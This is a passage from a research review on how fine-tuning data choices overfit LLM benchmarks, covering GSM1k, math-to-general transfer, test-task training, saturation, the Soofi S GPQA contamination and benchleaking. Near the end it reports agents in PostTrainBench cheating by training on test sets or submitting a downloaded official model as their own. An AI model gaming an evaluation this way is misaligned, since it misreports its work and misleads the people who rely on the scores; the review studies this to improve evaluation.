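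As the model improved at following constraints, its AlpacaEval score fell by 12 points. In one example, given a request that combined a profit calculation for a flower shop with a list of required words, it printed the words repeatedly and never did the calculation. A model trained with a second reward for general quality recovered most of the AlpacaEval loss but gained only 4.5 points on IFBench. It was trained for 1,100 steps and might have improved with more. Still, the first model's full 19-point gain is hard to separate from its tendency to prioritize the constraint over the request.

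Gains in other abilities don't guarantee better instruction following either. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), selected subsets of data improved scores on tests of knowledge and answer quality, but training on the full dataset did best on IFEval. Few studies include a second test of constraints, so small gains such as ADAPT's on IFEval and HumanEval are hard to interpret. Newer tests cover more than IFBench. *LIFT* (2026) adds constraints on content and constraints that apply to only part of an answer. It also comes with a training set, so developers could soon tune for it too.

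### Matched arithmetic problems and harder mathematics

GSM1k, the 1,205 problems that Zhang and colleagues commissioned to match GSM8K, controls for difficulty much better. They asked writers for problems with the same spread in the number of solution steps, then discarded some so that the sizes of the answers matched too. They checked the match in three ways. Annotators shown four GSM8K problems and one GSM1k problem picked out the GSM1k problem 21.8 percent of the time, barely better than the 20 percent expected from guessing. Other annotators solved an average of 4.1 GSM8K problems or 4.4 GSM1k problems in 15 minutes. Two language models trained only on data from before 2021, the year GSM8K appeared, also did about equally well on both sets.

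Those checks make it unlikely that difficulty explains the drop of up to 8 points on the new problems. Contamination explains only part of it. One of the most overfitted models was a version of Mistral trained using a second model's scores for each step of a solution. It assigned relatively low probability to the original test questions, which suggests that it hadn't memorised them. Zhang and colleagues mention two common ways of fitting a model to a benchmark as other likely causes: training on data that resembles the benchmark, and choosing the final version of a model by its benchmark score.

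The researchers ran their tests between April and July 2024, so these results are dated. Zhang and colleagues suggested that the leading models of that time were largely unaffected because strong models learn to reason well enough that overfitting no longer matters. Their evidence was that Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a drop.

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, tested newer models with up to a trillion parameters. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. The instruction-tuned version of Kimi K2 solved 94.2 percent of MATH-500, a 500-problem selection from MATH, and 76.3 percent of a set of altered problems. Llama 3 70B fell from 59.8 to 22.2 percent. But the problems were altered so that the familiar method of solution would fail. This makes them harder,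 so the drops don't measure overfitting the way GSM1k does.

The comparison with untuned models is not much more reliable. On MedCalc, a set of clinical calculations, the untuned version beat the tuned one for six of eight models. However, Munjal and colleagues generated the 20 attempts differently for the two groups. They forced the untuned models to start with 20 different first tokens, but sampled at random from the tuned ones.

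The prompt format and the grading program also had large effects. The tuned Llama 3 70B trailed the untuned version on GSM8K by 32.7 points without worked examples in the prompt, and by about 4 with eight examples. Changing the grading program reduced another model's deficit on MATH-500 from 10.8 points to 0.8. Because these results depend so much on the prompt or the grader, they are weak evidence of whether tuning improved or damaged mathematical reasoning.

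### Does training on mathematics help other abilities?

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined more than 20 released models with strong mathematics scores and found that many had not improved outside mathematics. Models trained with reinforcement learning generally transferred better than those trained with supervised fine-tuning. But the released models also differed in base model and data, so Huan and colleagues ran a controlled comparison.

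They trained one base model, Qwen3-14B, on about 47,000 mathematics problems. For supervised fine-tuning, they trained the model to reproduce correct solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. One version of these solutions included long reasoning, and the other was more direct. For reinforcement learning, the model wrote its own solutions and received a reward when the final answer was right.

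| Test | Untuned | Supervised, long reasoning | Supervised, direct | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (average of four tests) | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (instruction following) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
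| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| HaluEval (recognising false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

Reinforcement learning and supervised training on long reasoning give the clearest comparison, because both produced large gains in mathematics. Reinforcement learning also raised the code score by 11 points and left the IFEval score about the same, while supervised training lowered the code score by 8 points and the IFEval score by 27.

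The planning test inflates the apparent transfer to other kinds of reasoning, because the untuned model scored only 10.7 on it and every kind of training raised that to at least 65. If planning is left out, supervised training on long reasoning barely raises the average on science, code and medicine, from 36.6 to 37.5, while reinforcement learning still raises it substantially, to 46.2.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index, which is easy to misread. For each group of tests $g$, they calculate the average relative gain

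$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{tuned}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}},$$

where $B_g$ is the set of tests and $R_b$ is the score on test $b$. They then divide the gain on other tests by the gain in mathematics. A model that learned little mathematics has a small denominator, which can make its index enormous. The direct supervised version has an index of 741.5 for other reasoning, compared with 79.6 for reinforcement learning, even though its scores were lower on three of the four tests in that group. The scores themselves are a safer guide.

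### Supervised and reinforcement training

One explanation for the difference is that reinforcement learning changes the model less. Huan and colleagues measured how far training shifted the model's next-token probabilities. On IFEval prompts, the shift was 0.283 for the direct supervised version and 0.019 for the reinforcement-trained one. When asked for a resignation email with a title in double angle brackets, the reinforcement-trained model produced 14 tokens that the base model would have ranked differently. The supervised model with long reasoning produced 158, including many repetitions of "Wait", which apparently carried over from its mathematics solutions.

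The supervised models learned from another model's solutions, while the reinforcement-trained model learned from its own, so the comparison doesn't isolate reinforcement learning as the cause. Supervised training on the model's own correct solutions would help separate the effect of the training method from that of the source of the solutions. The very low HaluEval scores look more like a failure to answer in the expected form than a loss of knowledge. Mixing ordinary requests into the supervised data might prevent some of these failures.

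The Django study gives partial support to reinforcement learning. DeepSWE-Preview, whose developers used reinforcement learning, was the only model in the study that got better on more of the new tests than it got worse on. But it also started from a different base model, so the training method may not be the reason it improved.

The instruction-following experiments offer a closer comparison, though they use preference training, where the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, instead of supervised fine-tuning. Pyatkin and colleagues tested both methods on the same two starting models, with the same prompts and constraints.

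| Starting model and method | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised training: preference pairs | 76.9 | 25.2 |
| After supervised training: reinforcement | 85.8 | 28.6 |
| After preference training: preference pairs | 79.7 | 29.3 |
| After preference training: reinforcement | 89.7 | 30.6 |

Reinforcement learning led by 9 to 10 points on IFEval but by only 1 to 3 on IFBench, where the standard error of a score is about 2.6. Most of its advantage was therefore on the constraints used in training. This result and the 12-point drop on AlpacaEval are reasons not to assume that reinforcement learning protects against narrow gains. Conversely, Fu and colleagues' agents improved in mathematics after supervised fine-tuning alone.

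More recent work on reinforcement learning also complicates the conclusion that skill in mathematics spreads to other abilities. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) varied the training prompts and the source of the reward separately. Training on chat prompts, with another model scoring the answers, improved mathematics and code almost as much as training on mathematics problems. Performance on open-ended requests improved only when a model scored the answers, and it improved more as the training prompts became more open-ended. If chat prompts can raise mathematics scores that much, some of the gain probably comes from drawing out abilities the base model already had. The same could be true of the wide gains in Huan and colleagues' experiment, which also began with a base model. The newer experiments used models of 3 to 8 billion parameters and didn't include extended reasoning or long agent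 tasks.

According to *To Mix or To Merge* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 applied reinforcement learning to several subjects together, while those of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained separate specialist models and then combined them. *When Domains Interact* (2026) reports that subjects' effects on one another are asymmetric and depend on the order of training, as Siboni and Rostami found for supervised fine-tuning.

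Measuring those effects can improve the mixture. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) uses gradients to estimate how much training on one subject helps the others, then gives more training to the subjects that help most. The researchers trained models of 1.7 and 3 billion parameters on mathematics, programming, logic, simulation, tables and science. The average score across 14 benchmarks was 1.6 to 2.8 points higher than with other schedules, including one based only on how quickly the model was learning each subject. The benchmarks cover the same six subjects as the training data, so the gain shows that the method divided training among them better, but the study did not test abilities outside the mixture.

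## Evidence from released models and published training recipes

Outsiders can compare many released models, read the recipes that some developers publish, and look for test questions in training data or in a model's output. They usually can't compare a released model with the one that another mixture would have produced, because developers rarely publish the mixtures they tried and rejected.

### Preparing every model for the same test

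In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) asked why newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute. They suspected the cause was "training on the test task", their term for using knowledge of a benchmark's task during training without using its test questions. This includes putting instruction data into pretraining and choosing a data mixture by its benchmark scores, which the developers of Gemma and Llama 3 did for their pretraining mixtures.

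They tested 56 base models, which had no separate instruction-tuning stage, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, around when technical reports began to mention such practices. For each benchmark, they fitted

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \varepsilon .$$

$A$ is accuracy, $C$ is pretraining compute, $r$ is the score expected from guessing, and $c_e$ is the compute at which scores start to rise above guessing. $N$ is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' average lead at equal compute. This lead was 7.3 points on MMLU and 19.1 on GSM8K.

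They then fine-tuned every model on the same data. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The gap between newer and older models shrank to about half a point on both benchmarks, because the older models gained much more from the fine-tuning.

After heavy fine-tuning, only the gap between newer and older models disappeared. Models with more pretraining compute still did better, and the fitted equation explained more of the variation in scores than before (98.9 percent on MMLU, up from 94.3).

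Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also produced the gap deliberately. They fine-tuned one copy of each older model on task-specific data, which put the tuned copies ahead by 8.6 points on MMLU and 22.3 on GSM8K. When they fine-tuned both sets of copies further, the difference fell to 0.6 points. This shows that a modest amount of task-specific data is enough to produce a lead of the size observed in newer models, though it can't prove what the developers of those models did.

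### A skill that transfers with the format

In MMLU, the model normally picks from four listed options. ARC and HellaSwag were scored by checking which answer the model gave the highest probability after seeing the question without a list of options. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested models on all three benchmarks in both formats.

| Benchmark | Gap between newer and older models, options not listed | Gap, options listed | Gap, options listed, after equal fine-tuning |
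|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |

The newer models had a clear lead only when the options were listed. Their lead on MMLU therefore came mostly from being better at multiple-choice questions, and there is little sign that they knew more. Memorised test questions are also unlikely to explain it, since the same lead appeared on ARC and HellaSwag once the researchers changed the format to list the options.

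The usual check on a fitted mixture, testing it on a second benchmark, is much more informative when that benchmark also uses a different format. A developer who tuned a model for MMLU and then tested it on ARC in the same multiple-choice format would probably see a gain of several points. The model would have learned something useful beyond MMLU, but it would be a mistake to call this a gain in science knowledge.

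The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 mathematics problems can teach a model mathematics. The older models may have caught up by acquiring the same real skill as the newer ones. The result shows that relatively little extra training could reproduce the newer models' lead, but it doesn't show that the lead reflected no real skill.

The adjustment also changed the rankings. Before it, Qwen 1.5 looked better than Llama 2 at every level of compute, and the Pythia models did no better than guessing. Afterward, all three families followed much the same trend. The researchers found similar patterns on MMLU-Pro, GPQA, BBH, MuSR and the hardest MATH questions, and among 36 other models that developers had already tuned for instructions or chat.

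Benchmark gains in small models need particularly careful interpretation. Fine-tuning on 64,000 examples cut the compute at which MMLU scores rose above guessing by a factor of more than 20, from about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOPs to $5.6 \times 10^{20}$. A mixture that happens to teach a small model how to answer multiple-choice questions could therefore appear to have taught it much about law or chemistry.

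Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same extra training before comparing them, rather than banning any of these practices. Outsiders can do this only with models they can fine-tune, and it measures how well a model could perform after extra training, whereas most users want to know how it behaves now.

In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) recounts that statisticians advised researchers to keep test sets locked away, but machine-learning researchers put them online and benchmarks drove progress anyway. In an October 2026 interview with Quanta Magazine, *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art*, he calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". Both views fit the evidence on reused tests described earlier, where rankings held up on new ImageNet images even though absolute scores fell.

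### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which might suggest that a gain on one carries over to the rest. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) tested nine base models under identical conditions in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English*. The scores they list give a correlation of 0.98 between MMLU-Pro and BBH, and 0.89 between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval.

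Factor analysis is a common way to summarise such a table. In its simplest form, it treats the score of model $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$s_{mb} = a_b + \lambda_b\, g_m + e_{mb},$$

where $g_m$ is the model's general ability, $\lambda_b$ is how strongly the benchmark depends on it, and $e_{mb}$ is everything specific to that model on that benchmark. When the correlations are this high, $g$ explains most of the differences in scores.

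But the nine models differ in size, architecture, training compute and data, and any of these can raise all the scores at once. The correlations could therefore stay high even if no gain from instruction tuning carried over from one benchmark to another. Suppose that general ability varies across models with a standard deviation of 15 points, and that each developer's tuning adds an independent effect on each benchmark with a standard deviation of 3 points. The correlation between two benchmarks would then be $225/(225+9)$, or 0.96.

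Comparing models of similar strength removes some of this effect. Among the six of the nine models that score above 45 on MMLU-Pro, the correlation between MMLU-Pro and HumanEval falls to 0.13, while the one between MMLU-Pro and BBH stays at 0.96. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop shows that much of the original correlation between knowledge and code came from three weak models that did badly on everything.

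A developer choosing a mixture compares versions of a single model, which differ much less than these six models do. The developer therefore needs to know whether two benchmarks rise together when only the mixture changes. The controlled experiments test this directly, and sometimes the benchmarks don't rise together, as with IFEval and AlpacaEval in Diddee and Ippolito's comparison.

### Saturated benchmarks and private tests

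A benchmark stops being useful for comparing mixtures when good models all score about the same on it. GPQA is a recent example. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) described it in May as clearly saturated. Vals AI no longer adds new models to its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard, which covers the benchmark's best-known subset. The top score there was 95.45 percent on September 1, 2026, with the next two models less than a point behind.

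Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 benchmarks. They took the scores of the best and fifth-best models, $s_1$ and $s_5$, and compared the difference with its standard error:

$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{SE}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}.$$

The index $S$ is near 1 when the top five scores are too close to tell apart. Akhtar and colleagues count a value of at least 0.7 as high saturation, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

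They also tested whether keeping the questions private slows saturation, and found no meaningful difference between public and private benchmarks. They conclude that benchmark creators shouldn't rely on secrecy alone. But only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. If one of them had fallen on the other side of the threshold, the share of saturated private benchmarks would have changed by 25 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a large effect.

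The index depends on a debatable choice. To stop very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error as if a test with $n$ questions had only $\sqrt{n}$. If the best model scores 92 percent and the fifth scores 90 on a 400-question test, the index is 0.95, or very high saturation. With all 400 questions counted, it would be 0.38, or moderate. When the researchers counted every question on every benchmark, only 18.3 percent of the benchmarks stayed in the same category, although their order changed little. A longer test also has a smaller standard error, which automatically lowers the index, so the finding that larger test sets are less saturated partly results from how the index is defined.

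Even a firm result about private tests would be weak evidence about overfitting. Five models can score alike because they have all mastered the task, because their developers trained on similar questions, or because errors in the answer key limit their scores. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge that saturation is sometimes a sign of real progress, and Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* also treats it as less alarming than it looks.

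Private questions prevent a model from memorising the test, but they don't stop a developer from generating similar training data or choosing the mixture that scores best. If private tests do saturate as fast as public ones, that would suggest contamination isn't the main reason scores converge, but the reason could still be either benchmark-specific tuning or better models.

### Recipes that keep some benchmarks back

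A developer can learn more by setting some benchmarks aside before training starts. Lambert and colleagues did this for *Tülu 3* to find out how far their choices of data, algorithms and training settings had overfitted to the benchmarks they used during development. They did not examine results on the second set of benchmarks until the models were finished. The development set covered every skill they were aiming for, and the unseen set covered all of them except safety.

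The clearest result was in instruction following, where training data written around IFEval's constraints didn't improve performance on constraints it didn't cover. Scores on the development suite alone could not have shown this.

Unseen benchmarks are often harder than development ones, so comparing two mixtures on both suites is more useful than looking at the raw gap between development and unseen scores. If the mixture that scores higher in development also scores higher on the unseen tests by a similar margin, the choice has probably generalised.

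*Olmo 3* also used benchmark results to choose the data for its reinforcement learning stage. These runs were too slow and expensive to try many full mixtures, so the developers trained an intermediate instruction-tuned model on each dataset separately and tracked benchmark scores over the first 500 to 1,000 steps. They kept the most promising datasets, filtered them, and gave each domain roughly the same amount of data, with a little more for mathematics and instruction following because those had seemed most effective. They occasionally tested the whole mixture to check that training remained stable.

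They chose this mixture for the 7-billion-parameter model and reused it for the 32-billion-parameter one to save compute. The larger model therefore provides a partial check on the choice. A dataset that looked good only because of a lucky run on the small model shouldn't look good again on the large one, but a dataset that suited the benchmarks too narrowly would, because the benchmarks were the same.

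Outside tests give some evidence that the earlier, pretraining stage of *Olmo 3* wasn't overfitted to its development benchmarks. The developers kept MMLU-Pro and BBH out of their decisions about the base model. In tests by Droste and colleagues, the 32-billion-parameter base model trailed Gemma 3 27B by 3.2 points on the average of the English benchmarks, 3.3 on MMLU-Pro and 0.4 on BBH. It led Apertus 70B by 4.7 points on the average, 9.9 on MMLU-Pro and 16.9 on BBH. Overfitting should have made the model do relatively worse on the two held-out benchmarks, but compared with each of the other models, it did about as well on them as on the average, or better. This is a rough check, since the developers of the other models may have used MMLU-Pro and BBH in ways they haven't described.

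Holding a benchmark back also gets harder with each new model, because once a team publishes its scores on an unseen benchmark, the next team may start trying to improve on them. In *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, Nathan Lambert (2026), first author on *Tülu 3*, writes that it is easy to improve a score but hard to know which scores to improve.

### How reworded GPQA questions got into Soofi S

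Soofi S is an open German and English model with about 30 billion parameters, of which it uses about 3 billion for each token. Its developers, Droste and colleagues, added a dataset called QA-base to the later part of pretraining. They designed it to hold reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in both languages.

In July 2026, shortly after Droste and colleagues published the first version of their report, people examining the published dataset noticed that it also included reworded GPQA test questions, some of them from GPQA Diamond. The team confirmed this and found the cause. GPQA has no training questions. Its creators released all the questions as one set, which the hosting site labels "train" by default, and the software that built QA-base selected data by that label. The same mistake had added test questions from three other benchmarks, none of which the team had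 used to evaluate the model.

The contamination had not been apparent from benchmark scores. GPQA Diamond rose from 32.3 to 43.4 over this part of training, but gradually, with no jump when the contaminated data arrived. Over the same period, HumanEval rose by 18.3 points and the science and technology questions in MMLU by 9.0. Without a second run that left out the GPQA questions, nobody can tell how much of the 11-point rise came from contamination.

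The developers removed GPQA from their results and recalculated every model's averages. Soofi S still led the fully open models, with 77.3 in English against 75.8 for Olmo 3 32B, and 85.3 in German against 79.4 for Apertus 70B. The first version had also presented a group of benchmarks as held out, and their scores should have been the best evidence of generalisation. The developers withdrew this group because it included GPQA.

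Removing GPQA addresses the contamination but not the effect of training on questions from the other benchmarks. Coding tests offer one way to look for narrower gains. The table shows Soofi S's lead, in points, on two long-established tests and on LBPP, a newer one that Droste and colleagues describe as contamination-aware.

| Compared with | HumanEval | MBPP | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | +10.8 | +7.4 | −1.1 |
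| Nemotron 3 Nano | +1.6 | +2.7 | −7.1 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | +6.7 | +4.4 | −1.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | +12.9 | +11.4 | +4.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +13.6 | +3.5 | +8.6 |

Soofi S's lead is smaller on LBPP than on HumanEval in every row, and three of the five leads become deficits. Nemotron 3 Nano is the most useful comparison because it has the same architecture. The pattern would fit if some of Soofi S's coding skill were specific to the older tests. It could also mean that LBPP draws on something the other models learned better, though Soofi S keeps a good lead over Gemma on LBPP.

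To prevent a repeat, the developers now check each dataset against an approved list of genuine training sets, which addresses the cause directly. They also search the final mixture for runs of words shared with their benchmarks, but this search would probably have missed many of the GPQA questions, which were reworded and in some cases translated into German.

### Base models that write out test questions

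*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) distinguishes two practices that people often confuse. "Benchmaxxing" is optimising for a benchmark without seeing its test questions, for instance by generating similar examples. "Benchleaking" is a form of contamination in which the test questions themselves enter the training data.

The researchers gave four public base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some wrote out other questions from the same test, with the answers. A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it and the official answer, and none of it had been in the prompt. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3 percent of HumanEval this way, including the original spelling mistake in one problem, and 80.1 percent of GSM8K. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the figures were 9.1 and 0.8 percent.

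They then recalculated each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every leaked question as wrong.

| Base model | Original average | Leaked questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 85.17 | 68.55 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 80.01 | 75.03 |
| Hy3-preview | 79.86 | 78.55 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 77.95 | 76.48 |

ERNIE falls from first place to last, but the adjustment is severe because it assumes that the model could not have answered any leaked question without the leak. In the published figures, ERNIE scored 91.21 on GSM8K before the adjustment and 17.21 after it. Questions with no detected leak make up 19.9 percent of the test, so these scores imply that the model answered about 86 percent of them correctly, compared with 92 percent of the leaked ones. On OpenBookQA, a science test, the same calculation gives about 97 percent for questions with no detected leak and 99 percent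 for leaked ones.

If the model memorised only the questions it reproduced, that would suggest a real ability close to the original score, but it may have memorised others in part, which a strict search would miss. ERNIE's true level on GSM8K could lie anywhere between the two published scores. New questions of matched difficulty, like those in GSM1k, would measure it better.

Leaks of this kind also complicate tests of instruction-tuning mixtures on such a base model. Comparing two mixtures on the same base model removes part of the problem, because the model has memorised the same questions in both cases. But a mixture full of grade-school word problems might still be better at bringing out memorised GSM8K answers, and would then appear to teach mathematics better.

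Evidence of leaks after pretraining is less direct. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeats MaxxBench, a test that changes the requirements or starting code of 89 software tasks. Kimi K3.1 Pro solved 83.8 percent of the original tasks and 68.0 percent of the changed ones, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash dropped from 75.8 percent to 62.5 percent. However, the changed tasks could be harder, and there is no untuned model to compare with.

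The researchers also checked whether Kimi K3.1 Pro would state rules that appear only in a benchmark's hidden tests. It did so while solving 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task was to harmonise a melody in the style of Bach, and the model listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checks. A model might produce standard choral ranges from general training data, so this example alone proves little. In an earlier audit, the model kept following a hidden rule after the auditors edited the task to contradict it, which is stronger evidence.

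These cases don't show how common the problem is. Researchers learned about the GPQA questions because the developers of Soofi S had published their data, and they could test ERNIE because its base model is public. Neither method works if a company releases neither its data nor its base model, so the known cases partly reflect how open developers are. People also look harder at models that are new or surprisingly good. Estimating how common the problem is would require checking a random sample of models, which nobody has done.

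Published scores are also a selective sample. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) reports that companies now announce results mainly in press releases and blog posts, where they highlight selected benchmarks.

### AI agents that tune a model for one benchmark

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests about as pure a form of benchmark fitting as anyone has studied, and unlike in the individual cases, the number of attempts is known. It gives an AI agent a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one GPU to raise the model's score. The agent finds or generates the training data, decides how to mix it, trains the model, checks the result and tries again.

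In the original tests, the best agent averaged 23.2 percent, compared with 51.1 percent for the official instruction-tuned versions of the same models. By November, agents had closed much of that gap on at least one model. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports these scores for Qwen3-4B. BFCL tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. The average also includes AIME, a mathematics competition, and HealthBench, which tests answers about health.

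| Tuned by | BFCL | GSM8K | HumanEval | GPQA | Arena Hard | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own developers | 84.0 | 82.2 | 70.1 | 33.3 | 49.2 | 44.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.5 | 75.0 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 13.6 | 36.5 |
| Opus 4.8 | 47.0 | 51.5 | 29.0 | 27.7 | 37.2 | 30.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol beat the official model by 9.5 points on BFCL, where answers follow a strict format, but fell far short of it on the open-ended requests of Arena Hard. The comparison favours the agents, because they can target one benchmark at a time while the official model has to do well on everything. Narrow benchmarks with a fixed answer format seem to be the easiest to fit.

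Some agents cheated by training on the test set, or by downloading an official instruction-tuned model and submitting it as their own. According to the website for *PostTrainBench*, Opus 4.6 had 12 contamination flags in 84 runs, mostly on HumanEval, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had none. That rate of one in seven is high, but it comes from one agent working alone under time pressure. It can't be applied to human teams, who have reputations to protect and usually more time.

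These flags make it important to inspect the runs behind any ranking. Apidog's *GLM-5.2 Benchmarks and Specs* repeats a claim by the Chinese company Z.ai that its GLM-5.2 is the best open-source model on PostTrainBench. The claim is plausible, because *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government testing centre CAISI, judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. But a capable model could still have used test questions in its training runs, and only the logs and training data from those runs could show whether it did.

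PostTrainBench also leaves the question of transfer open, because each agent's score comes from the benchmark it was told to improve. The tuned models already exist, so it would take little extra work to run each one on the other six benchmarks and measure how ten hours of fitting to one benchmark changed performance on the rest.
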